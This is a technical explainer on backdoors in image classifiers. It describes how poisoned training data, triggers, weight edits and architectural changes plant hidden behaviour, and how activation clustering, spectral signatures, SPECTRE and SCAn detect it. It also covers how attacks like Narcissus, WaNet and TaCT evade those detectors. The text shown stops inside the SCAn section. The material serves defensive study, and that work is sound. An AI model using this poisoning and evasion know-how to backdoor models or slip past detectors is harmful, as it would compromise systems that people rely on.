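# Backdoor detection in image classifiers: activation clustering, differential privacy and other methods, and what carries over to language models

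## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what counts as detecting one?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor (or trojan) is hidden behaviour in the network that appears only when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other pictures the network works as its owner expects. In the best-known example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to find and classify American traffic signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits when the sticker was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb, and 93.7% when it was a flower. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and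 photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor. Someone who downloads a network, or pays another company to train one, usually checks its accuracy on held-back images, and none of those carries the trigger. The yellow-square network averaged 89.3% on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, and the flower network reached 90.2%. A backdoor can also survive partial retraining. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

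### The parts of an attack

Write the clean training set $D$ as $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a picture and its label. The attacker chooses some of the pictures, applies a trigger function $T$ to them and attaches labels $y'_i$. In notation close to that of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, the network then trains on the poisoned set

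$$D_p = D \cup \{(T(x_i),\, y'_i) : i \in I_p\}, \qquad \rho = \frac{|I_p|}{N}$$

where $I_p$ lists the chosen pictures and $\rho$ is the poisoning rate. Some attackers overwrite the originals instead of adding copies, which changes the rate slightly: copies equal to 10% of the original set make up 9.1% of the enlarged one.

The source class is the true class of the picture that carries the trigger, here the stop sign. The target class is the one the backdoor makes the network assign, here the speed limit. Many backdoors work on pictures from any class. Others, which *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) calls partial or source-specific, work only on pictures from one class.

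Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. For a network $f$ and a target class $t$, the attack success rate is the probability that $f(T(x)) = t$ on test pictures, and the clean accuracy is the probability that $f(x) = y$ when no trigger is present. The attacker wants both to be high. As written, the formula for attack success also counts test pictures that already belong to the target class. On a balanced ten-class test set, even a network with no backdoor would score about 10%, so the attack success rate depends on whether the evaluator leaves those pictures out.

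The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned pictures have wrong labels. A person who looked through them would notice. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, because the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class. Just adding a trigger to those pictures barely works. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that a network can already recognise a correctly labelled bird from its beak and wings, so it learns only a weak link between the trigger and "bird". The paper's method also alters the poisoned pictures slightly to make their natural features harder to use.

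Narcissus, a later clean-label attack, changes the trigger instead. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that an arbitrary trigger required poisoning as much as 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used optimisation to find a trigger that resembles the target class as a network represents it. With this trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the whole training set, was enough. On Tiny ImageNet, they poisoned the same share of the whole set and sent 85.81% of triggered test pictures to the target class. But Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so 0.05% of the whole set is 10% of the target class. Poisoning rates for the whole set are therefore easy to misread, since a detector that examines one class at a time would be looking for a much larger share of poisoned pictures on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

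A trigger can also be a second image mixed faintly into the whole picture, as in the Blend attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) computes each poisoned picture as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original picture, $k$ is the second image (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of $k$. In a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 photographs, 115 such pictures could push attack success above 80%. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ small in the training data, where someone might notice the second image, and raise it when using the backdoor.

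Other triggers have no fixed appearance. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator that makes a new trigger for every picture, and a trigger made for one picture does not work on another. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bent each picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. They used the same smooth warping field every time, but the pixels it changes differ from picture to picture. During training they also showed the network pictures with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor. WaNet fooled human inspectors on 28% of the pictures they judged, while each of four older kinds of trigger fooled them on less than 8%. Such attacks are hard to detect with any method that looks for a single reusable patch.

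### Three ways in

The weakest attacker can only contribute data. The Blend experiments assumed this kind of attacker, who adds a few images to the training set without access to the rest of it or to the network. WaNet assumes a stronger attacker, who runs the whole training process and delivers the trained network. Such an attacker can also edit the network's weights directly, in which case a clean training set is no evidence that the network is free of backdoors.

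A backdoor can also sit in the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that exists before any training. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection that carries the original picture straight to a layer near the output, where a small fixed calculation checks for a black-and-white checkerboard of three by three pixels. The calculation adds almost nothing to the layer's output unless the checkerboard is present, in which case it adds a very large number that disrupts the classification. They tested three networks, backdoored through poisoned data, edited weights and architecture respectively, by wiping all the weights and retraining on a new set of faces. Only the architectural backdoor survived, and it still cut accuracy to chance whenever the checkerboard was present. However, it doesn't let the attacker choose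 which wrong class the network outputs.

### What a defender can look for

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different jobs, and they suit people in different positions.

Sample detection means finding the poisoned examples in a training set. It falls to whoever trains the network, because it requires the data and usually control over the training. Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), needs no separate set of trusted pictures. The method in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does need one, by default 30 clean pictures for each class, or 3,000 for a dataset with a hundred classes. Training with differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the network, which can weaken an attack but does not by itself show which examples are poisoned.

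Model detection means determining whether a finished network contains a backdoor. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on this problem because many organisations get their networks from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a pattern that behaves like the hidden trigger, which takes a lot of computation. Weight analysis examines the network's parameters without running any pictures through it. It is fast, but works best when the defender has reference models, which are comparable networks already known to be clean or backdoored. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that one method of this general kind, a classifier of classifiers, requires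 training thousands of reference models.

Some detection methods are designed to work with much less data or access to the network. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes a defender who has a few clean images and can only query the network. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses no images and queries the final part of the network.

Input detection flags images that contain the trigger as they reach a network in use. The defender may have neither the training data nor the weights. For object detectors, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) assumes access only to the network's final decisions and some publicly available images. The drawback of input detection is that it can't reveal a backdoor until someone tries to use it.

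| Family of methods | What it tries to find | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering and related methods | Poisoned training examples | Training data and a network trained on it; for some methods, trusted clean images |
| Differentially private training | Nothing by itself; it limits the effect of each training example | Training data and control of training |
| Trigger inversion | A backdoored network | The network and, usually, a few clean images |
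| Weight analysis | A backdoored network | The weights and, usually, reference models |
| Run-time tests | A triggered input | Access to the running network; for some methods, clean images |

These assumptions matter as much as the scores, because a method that scores well in a paper can still be useless to someone without the trusted set of clean examples it needs. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) describes having such a set as a standard assumption in the field. It reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training, when the defender often has the least to work with.

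Removing a backdoor is a separate task from detecting one. A defender may prune, fine-tune or retrain the network, but Reese and colleagues regard complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem.

### Activations and scores

Many detectors work from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. Unless stated otherwise, "activations" here means those of the last hidden layer, which feeds the final class scores. In the small digit classifier that Gu and colleagues also attacked, this layer produces 512 numbers per picture. Their results give some reason to look inside the network. In one of their traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only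 when the trigger was present.

A detector typically gives each example a suspicion score, and the defender flags everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned examples but also flags more clean ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under a curve. For AUROC, the curve plots the share of poisoned examples caught against the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

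AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flags that are correct, against the share of poison caught. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that its baseline varies, because guessing earns an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the data. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, the baseline is 0.01.

Suppose 600 of the 60,000 images in a training set are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned images with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 570 poisoned images and 2,970 of the 59,400 clean ones, so only 16% of the images it flags are poisoned. Yet an ROC curve drawn with straight lines through that single operating point has an AUROC of 0.95, and it would have the same AUROC if half the images were poisoned.

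Better detectors reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues report average detection above 99.5% and false alarms below 2% on each of their datasets. In the example, a detector with exactly those rates would flag 597 poisoned images and 1,188 clean ones, so a third of its flags would be right. Narrowing the search helps more, and their method does this by first picking out suspicious classes and checking only those. If such a step correctly narrowed the example to one class of 6,000 images that held all 600 poisoned ones, the original detector would raise only 270 false alarms, and 68% of its flags would be right.

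Even when poison is rare, the choice between AUROC and AUPR depends on what the defender does with the flags. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the common belief that AUPR is simply better in such cases is wrong. AUROC treats all false alarms alike, while AUPR gives more weight to those among the highest scores. If a person has to inspect each flagged picture, false alarms near the top of the list waste the most effort, and AUPR reflects that. If the defender just deletes every flagged picture and retrains, losing 2,970 clean images out of 59,400 may be quite tolerable, and the missed poison is the greater worry. In the example, 30 poisoned images survive among 56,460, a rate of about 0.05%. Narcissus succeeded at that rate, though a plain sticker might well fail.

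## How does activation clustering find poisoned training images?

Activation clustering is a form of sample detection. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then looks for poisoned images by examining the network's activations. Chen and colleagues believed it was the first such method to need no trusted data.

A backdoored network can give a stop sign with a sticker and an ordinary speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. It labels the ordinary sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign, and the poisoned one because it has learned that the features of a stop sign plus the sticker also mean "speed limit". The activations for the two images may still differ. If they do, the images labelled "speed limit" form two groups in activation space, one of which contains the poisoned images. Activation clustering depends on this assumption, called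 latent separability.

### From activations to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data, backdoor included. The defender then runs every training image through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer, sorts them by class, and analyzes each class separately. In tests on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues found that using the last hidden layer alone worked better than adding earlier layers, which respond to low-level features such as edges and probably only add noise.

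Each image produces a list of several hundred activations, which is hard to cluster because in so many dimensions near and far points end up at similar distances. Chen and colleagues therefore reduced each list to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Using 6 or 14 numbers worked about as well. Principal component analysis, the more common technique, worked less well. It keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

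The last step of the search is 2-means clustering, which divides the shortened activations $a$ of one class into two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{a \in C_1} \lVert a - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + \sum_{a \in C_2} \lVert a - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

The algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two provisional means, recomputes the means, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned images, so the defender has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

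### Three rules for judging a cluster

Chen and colleagues recommend a rule called exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and has the new network classify the removed images. Let $l$ be the number of images it puts in their labelled class, and $p$ the number it puts in the most common other class. If $l/p$ is below a threshold, by default 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

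Suppose 2-means has split off 150 images labelled "1" and the new network classifies 135 of them as 0 and 2 as 1. Then $l/p = 2/135$, or about 0.015, and the defender concludes that the cluster is poison. The new network's training data never paired the trigger with the wrong label, so the network classified the images by the rest of their content. The result also shows that the poison came from class 0, which helps in repairing the network.

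The rule works only if the removed cluster contains nearly all the poisoned images. If enough of them remain in the training set, the new network learns the backdoor again and classifies the removed images as their labelled class, which makes them look clean. The rule also relies on the poisoned images having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images labelled as birds really do show birds, so even a network without the backdoor should classify most of them as birds, and they look clean too.

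The second rule compares the sizes of the clusters, so it doesn't require training another network. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 15% poison should split 15/85. The defender estimates the largest share of a class that an attacker could poison and flags any cluster smaller than that share.

The third rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one point, let $u$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $v$ its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is $(v-u)/\max(u,v)$, and the silhouette score of the class is the average over all its points. A score near 0 means the clusters overlap, and a score near 1 means they are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the smaller cluster as poisoned if the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10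 and 0.15.

They tested all three rules on poisoned and clean versions of the same classes. These are their results for images, where "7+" is the digits 7, 8 and 9 merged into one class. In the poisoned versions, 15% of the images were poisoned, except for the warning signs, where 30% were.

| Class | Ratio $l/p$, clean | Ratio $l/p$, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Silhouette, poisoned |
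|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15.18 | 0.01 | 47% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Digit 1 | 8.92 | 0 | 42% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Digit 2 | 8.35 | 0.01 | 43% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Digit 3 | 6.49 | 0.01 | 44% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Digit 4 | 15.47 | 0 | 30% | 15% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Digit 5 | 9.4 | 0 | 37% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Digits 7+ | 23.74 | 0.01 | 30% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Speed-limit signs | 3.54 | 0.13 | 37% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
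| Warning signs | 5.83 | 0 | 45% | 29% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With exclusionary reclassification, every poisoned class scored 0.13 or lower and every clean class scored 3.54 or higher, all far from the threshold of 1.

The other two rules, based on cluster size and silhouette score, separate clean and poisoned classes much less clearly. The clean 4s and the clean 7+ class split 30/70, while the poisoned warning signs split 29/71, leaving almost no room for a cutoff between them. A defender who chose 35%, as several later researchers did, would delete nearly a third of the images in each of those two clean classes. The silhouette scores overlap. The poisoned warning signs scored 0.09, the same as the clean ones, although Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher. With a threshold of 0.12, the rule would catch seven of the nine poisoned classes and raise no false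 alarms. At 0.10, it would still miss the warning signs and wrongly flag three clean classes. Since the suggested range came from these same experiments, it's also unclear how well it would work on other data.

### The original experiments

Most of the tests used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and images with the trigger were labeled as the next digit, so a 3 was labeled 4 and a 9 was labeled 0. With 10% of each class poisoned, Chen and colleagues report that clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead was right for only 58.6% of the images, below the 90% that would come from calling every image clean.

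The size of this advantage is less certain than it looks because it depends on how much of the class is poison. For the digit 0, activation clustering has an accuracy of 99.89% and an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of poison caught, of 99.83%. If 10% of the class were poison, an accuracy of 99.89% would allow an F1 score of at most about 99.45%. The two reported numbers do agree if a third of the class is poison, and at that rate clustering the raw pixels reached 90.8% accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that activation clustering performed about equally well at 10%, 15% and 33% poison, so its own score may not depend much on the rate.

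On LISA, a set of American traffic signs cut from video frames, they repeated the stop-sign attack with an image like a Post-it note as the trigger. Clustering separated the poison perfectly at 15% and at 33%. They give no result for lower rates because they could not get a backdoor to work with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. (They also poisoned a classifier of film reviews, with similar success.)

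If a class is varied, 2-means might separate its subgroups, such as 7s and 9s, instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by poisoning the merged 7+ class, once with 6s and once with 4s, 5s and 6s together. Accuracy was at least 99.9% both times. They got 100% on the warning signs, a class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, after poisoning it with both stop signs and speed limits.

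Their explanation is that a network learns only the distinctions it needs during training. It has to tell 4s from 7s, and a poisoned 4 still looks like a 4, so its activations stay close to those of ordinary 4s. It doesn't need to tell 7s from 9s when both have the same label. A plot of the activations supported this. The poisoned images lay near the clean images of their source classes, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated from each other.

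A person can also inspect a cluster before deleting it. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at a mosaic of its images or at their average. In their experiments, the average of the suspect cluster labelled "0" looked like a 9, and the mosaic of the suspect cluster labelled as speed-limit signs was full of stop signs with notes on them.

To repair a network, the defender can delete the poisoned images and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. Continued training on the corrected labels teaches the network that a 3 with the trigger is still a 3. On a version of MNIST with 33% poison, this second method took 14 epochs (passes through the training images) on the relabelled images alone, while retraining from scratch took 80 epochs on the full set. The error rate for each digit, measured on clean and triggered test images together, fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

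Chen and colleagues also considered whether an attacker could get round the method. An attacker who can only contribute data would need poisoned images whose activations resemble those of the target class in a network that has not been trained yet. Small, carefully computed changes to the pixels might achieve this, but the attacker would probably have to make similar changes to every picture when using the backdoor. That is far less convenient than sticking a note on a sign. They concluded that there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" and called for further work. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) later circumvented it with poisoned data alone, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

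### Why the method fails when poison is rare

An attacker can evade activation clustering without a specially designed attack by using little enough poison. In all the image experiments above, poisoned images made up at least 10% of the target class. Below that level, 2-means itself has trouble separating poisoned images from clean ones.

When 2-means splits $n$ points into clusters of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the sum of squared distances that it is minimising falls by

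$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

Suppose a share $r$ of a class is poison, and its centre lies at a distance $d$ from the centre of the clean images. Separating the two groups reduces the sum by $n\,r(1-r)\,d^2$. But 2-means could also cut the clean images in half. If they form a round, normally distributed cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, this reduces the sum by about $\frac{2}{\pi}\,n(1-r)\,\sigma^2$. Isolating the poison is the better split only if

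$$d > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi r}} \approx \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}$$

As poison gets rarer, its activations must lie further from the clean ones before 2-means puts them in a separate cluster. At 33% poison, the two groups need to be only 1.4 standard deviations apart. The required distance rises to 2.1 at 15%, 4.6 at 3%, and over 11 at 0.5%, the share of the target class with which Narcissus succeeded on CIFAR-10. Real activations don't form round clusters, so the exact values will differ, but the pattern is general.

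If 2-means splits a class badly, none of the three rules can correct the error. Suppose a class has 5,150 images, 150 of them poisoned, and 2-means cuts it in half with all the poison on one side. If the defender removes that half and retrains, the new network might put about 2,300 of the removed clean images in their labelled class and all 150 poisoned ones in a single source class. The ratio $l/p$ is then about 15, so the half would easily pass as clean. The class would also pass the size rule, because the two halves are equal.

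In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) measured the effect on MNIST. They used a 3×3-pixel trigger and wrong labels, and averaged the results over ten choices of target digit. They judged clusters by relative size and set one cutoff for all rates, aiming for false alarms on 5% of clean images.

| Poisoned share of the target class | AUROC | Poison caught at the fixed cutoff |
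|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 39.5% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79.2% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 99.4% |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0% |

At a poison rate of 2.5%, the detector was little better than guessing. At 35.9%, 2-means separated the poison almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster was too large for the cutoff to flag. At 55%, the poison was the larger cluster, so any cutoff that flagged something flagged the clean images. Guo and colleagues found no cutoff that worked at every rate. Clean-label attacks were even harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.610 at 13.4% and 0.746 at 18.6%, counting only successful attacks.

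The row for 9.6% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect result that Chen and colleagues report for 10%. A possible reason is that Guo and colleagues took their poisoned images from all nine other digits, while Chen and colleagues took those for each class from just one. Poisoned images from many digits may be more spread out, and so harder to group into a small cluster. The merged-class tests also used several sources, but at higher poisoning rates.

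Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, had more success near 10%, using a small network and a size cutoff of 35%. Tamang expressed the poisoning rate $\rho$ as a share of the whole set. If the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the set, and the attacker relabels existing images, then the poisoned share of that class becomes

$$r = \frac{\rho}{q+\rho}$$

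The target class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so poisoning 1% of the whole set makes 9.1% of that class poison. Activation clustering caught 91.6% of these poisoned images. When 5% of the whole set was poisoned, or a third of the class, it caught 96.0%. At 10%, or half the class, it flagged no images in any of five runs, while the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images with the trigger. On a set of chest X-rays with only two classes, poisoning 10% of the whole set made 28% of the target class poison, and the method caught at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run with no false alarms.

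Tamang also ran the method on CIFAR-10 with no poison. Three of five runs gave no false alarms, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. Tamang doesn't explain this. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the counts would fit one clean class splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other, much as the clean 4s did in the original experiments.

*Backdoor defenses*, a thesis by Milakovic (2021), reports far more false alarms in a test on German traffic signs. The test used the version of activation clustering in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Two of the backdoors used 14 and 29 poisoned images, or 2% and 4% of the source class. The method removed none of these images but discarded about 30% of the whole training set in one case and 33% in the other, roughly what it would discard by deleting the smaller cluster of almost every class. After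 the models were retrained on the remaining images, the attack success rates rose from 51.5% to 60.0% and from 97.4% to 100%. The method caught more than 80% of the poisoned images in larger attacks, at 8% and 10% of the source class.

Finding most of the poisoned images may not be enough to remove the backdoor, however. In another of Milakovic's tests, the method found 194 of 258 poisoned images, but retraining on the remaining images lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 95.2% to 93.7%.

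Qi and colleagues show most clearly how much the trigger matters at low poisoning rates. They put 150 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, 0.3% of the whole set and about 3% of the target class, and tested six existing attacks with three runs of each. Against a simple patch, activation clustering with a 35% cutoff removed all the poisoned images, along with 7.1% of the clean ones, and attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.1%. It removed no poisoned images from the Blend attack or from an attack that uses a different invisible trigger for each image. Against the other three attacks, it removed an average of 30.6%, 33.1% and 33.3% of the poisoned images, probably because it worked in one run out of three and failed in the other two.

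With 300 poisoned images, activation clustering removed 85.3% of the Blend poison, but also 16.1% of the clean images. It removed none of the poison with invisible triggers, although the activations contained the information needed to find it. SPECTRE, a later detector based on robust statistics, removed at least 96% of the poison in all six attacks with only 150 poisoned images, though it was given the approximate number to look for.

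## How do other methods find poison in a model's activations?

Activation clustering can miss poison even when the activations contain enough information to find it, because 2-means chooses the split that most reduces the spread of the class. Other methods analyze the same activations differently, or change the training to make the poison easier to detect.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of dividing a class into two clusters. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then takes one class at a time. Let $h_i$ be the activations for image $i$ and $\bar h$ their average over the class. The defender subtracts $\bar h$ from every $h_i$ and finds the top singular vector $v$, the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most. The score of image $i$ is

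$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch.

The method needs no trusted images, but it needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned ones. The defender removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the method does not identify the target class. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 500 means removing 750 images from each of ten classes, or 15% of the training set. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

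To see when the scores work, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned activations. Let $V_{\text{clean}}(u)$ and $V_{\text{poison}}(u)$ be the variances of the two groups along a direction $u$ of length 1. The variance of the whole class along $u$ is

$$V(u) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(\Delta\cdot u)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,V_{\text{clean}}(u) + \varepsilon\,V_{\text{poison}}(u)$$

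The first term is the extra variance that comes from the gap between the two averages, and it is largest along the line that joins them. If it is large enough to outweigh the ordinary variation, $v$ points roughly along that line and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that this happens if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

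Some threshold then has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images below it. (For a finite sample, their proof needs $10\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ and enough images.)

With 10% poison, the condition requires a squared distance of at least $60\sigma^2$, so the averages must lie at least 7.7 standard deviations apart. With 1% poison, it requires $600\sigma^2$, or 24.5 standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at shorter distances. However, the required distance grows with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, as it does for 2-means, so rare poison remains a problem.

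Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. They used activations from slightly before the last hidden layer, which gave the best results on average. The hardest of their main examples had 250 planes labelled as birds, and the backdoor worked on 74.2% of triggered test images. The method missed 57 of the 250, but retraining still reduced attack success to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With 500 poisoned planes, it missed only 7. They also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean images more varied, and the method found every poisoned car in that class in all eight reported runs.

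*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code. The attacks it tested succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### SPECTRE: rescaling the activations first

The $\sigma^2$ in the condition limits the variance in every direction. If clean images vary a lot in one direction, that variation can hide poison that stands out clearly in another. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this was the usual reason spectral scores failed.

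Suppose clean activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 2.5% of the class is poison, shifted by 20 units in the second direction. The shift raises the variance in the second direction to about 11. The top singular vector still points in the first direction, so the scores miss the poison, even though it lies 20 standard deviations from the clean images. If the defender first whitens the activations by dividing each direction by its clean standard deviation, the variances become 1 and about 11. The top singular vector then points in the second direction, and the scores detect the poison.

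The defender doesn't know which images are clean, but whitening with the covariance of the whole class (the matrix that describes how the class varies in every direction) would make both variances 1 and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that, under simplified assumptions, the top direction after this whitening is random. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, an algorithm designed to recover the average and covariance of the clean majority even when a small share of the points is corrupt.

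Reliable estimation in 4,096 dimensions would take far more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class, so SPECTRE first reduces the activations to at most about a hundred dimensions. It then whitens them and scores each whitened vector $\tilde h_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

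where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened activations. With $\alpha = 0$ the score counts all directions equally, and with very large $\alpha$ it counts only the top one. Hayase and colleagues chose $\alpha = 4$, because poison can spread over several directions. In a test with 500 poisoned images, using the top direction alone missed 118 of them, while $\alpha = 4$ missed none.

The SPECTRE paper compares its method with spectral signatures and with clustering by adding poisoned images of trucks to the 5,000 images of deer in CIFAR-10's training set. Some of the attacks split the poisoned images into groups, each with a different trigger, and then used all the triggers together at test time. The table gives the attack success rate after each method had removed the images it flagged and the network was retrained.

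| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
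| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With 125 images poisoned by a one-pixel trigger, both older methods made the backdoor stronger, because they removed clean deer images and left most of the poison. However, Hayase and colleagues changed the original clustering method slightly. They specified which cluster to use, then removed a random selection of its images, up to 1.5 times the number of poisoned images. If the cluster also held many clean images, a random selection would miss much of the poison.

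Whitening accounts for most of SPECTRE's advantage at low poisoning rates. In a test with 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, scoring without whitening found none of them, ordinary whitening raised that to 51, and robust whitening to 124. SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in nine clean-label tests, the smallest of which used 62 poisoned images. It needs no trusted images but, like spectral signatures, it requires an estimate of how many images are poisoned.

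### SCAn: comparing one class with the others

An attacker can also make the poisoned activations less distinctive. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first investigated why ordinary triggers stand out. They poisoned GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, using triggered images from only one class. The network then assigned 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes to the target class. When they put the trigger on random images that showed no sign, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. The trigger was enough on its own, so the activations mostly reflected the trigger and not the rest of the image.

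The TaCT attack prevents this by adding cover images, which are pictures of signs from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network has to learn that the trigger changes the label only for the source class. With attack images making up 2% of the training set and cover images 1%, the backdoor worked on 98.0% of triggered images from the source class and 4.7% of those from other classes. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones.

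To detect source-specific backdoors of this kind, Tang and colleagues developed SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer. It treats the activations of an image in class $t$ as the sum of two parts,

$$h = \mu_t + e$$

where $\mu_t$ is the same for the whole class and $e$ is the variation between images, such as lighting or viewing angle. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class. The defender can then estimate its covariance $S$ from trusted images of all classes together, which gives a much better picture of normal variation than one possibly poisoned class.

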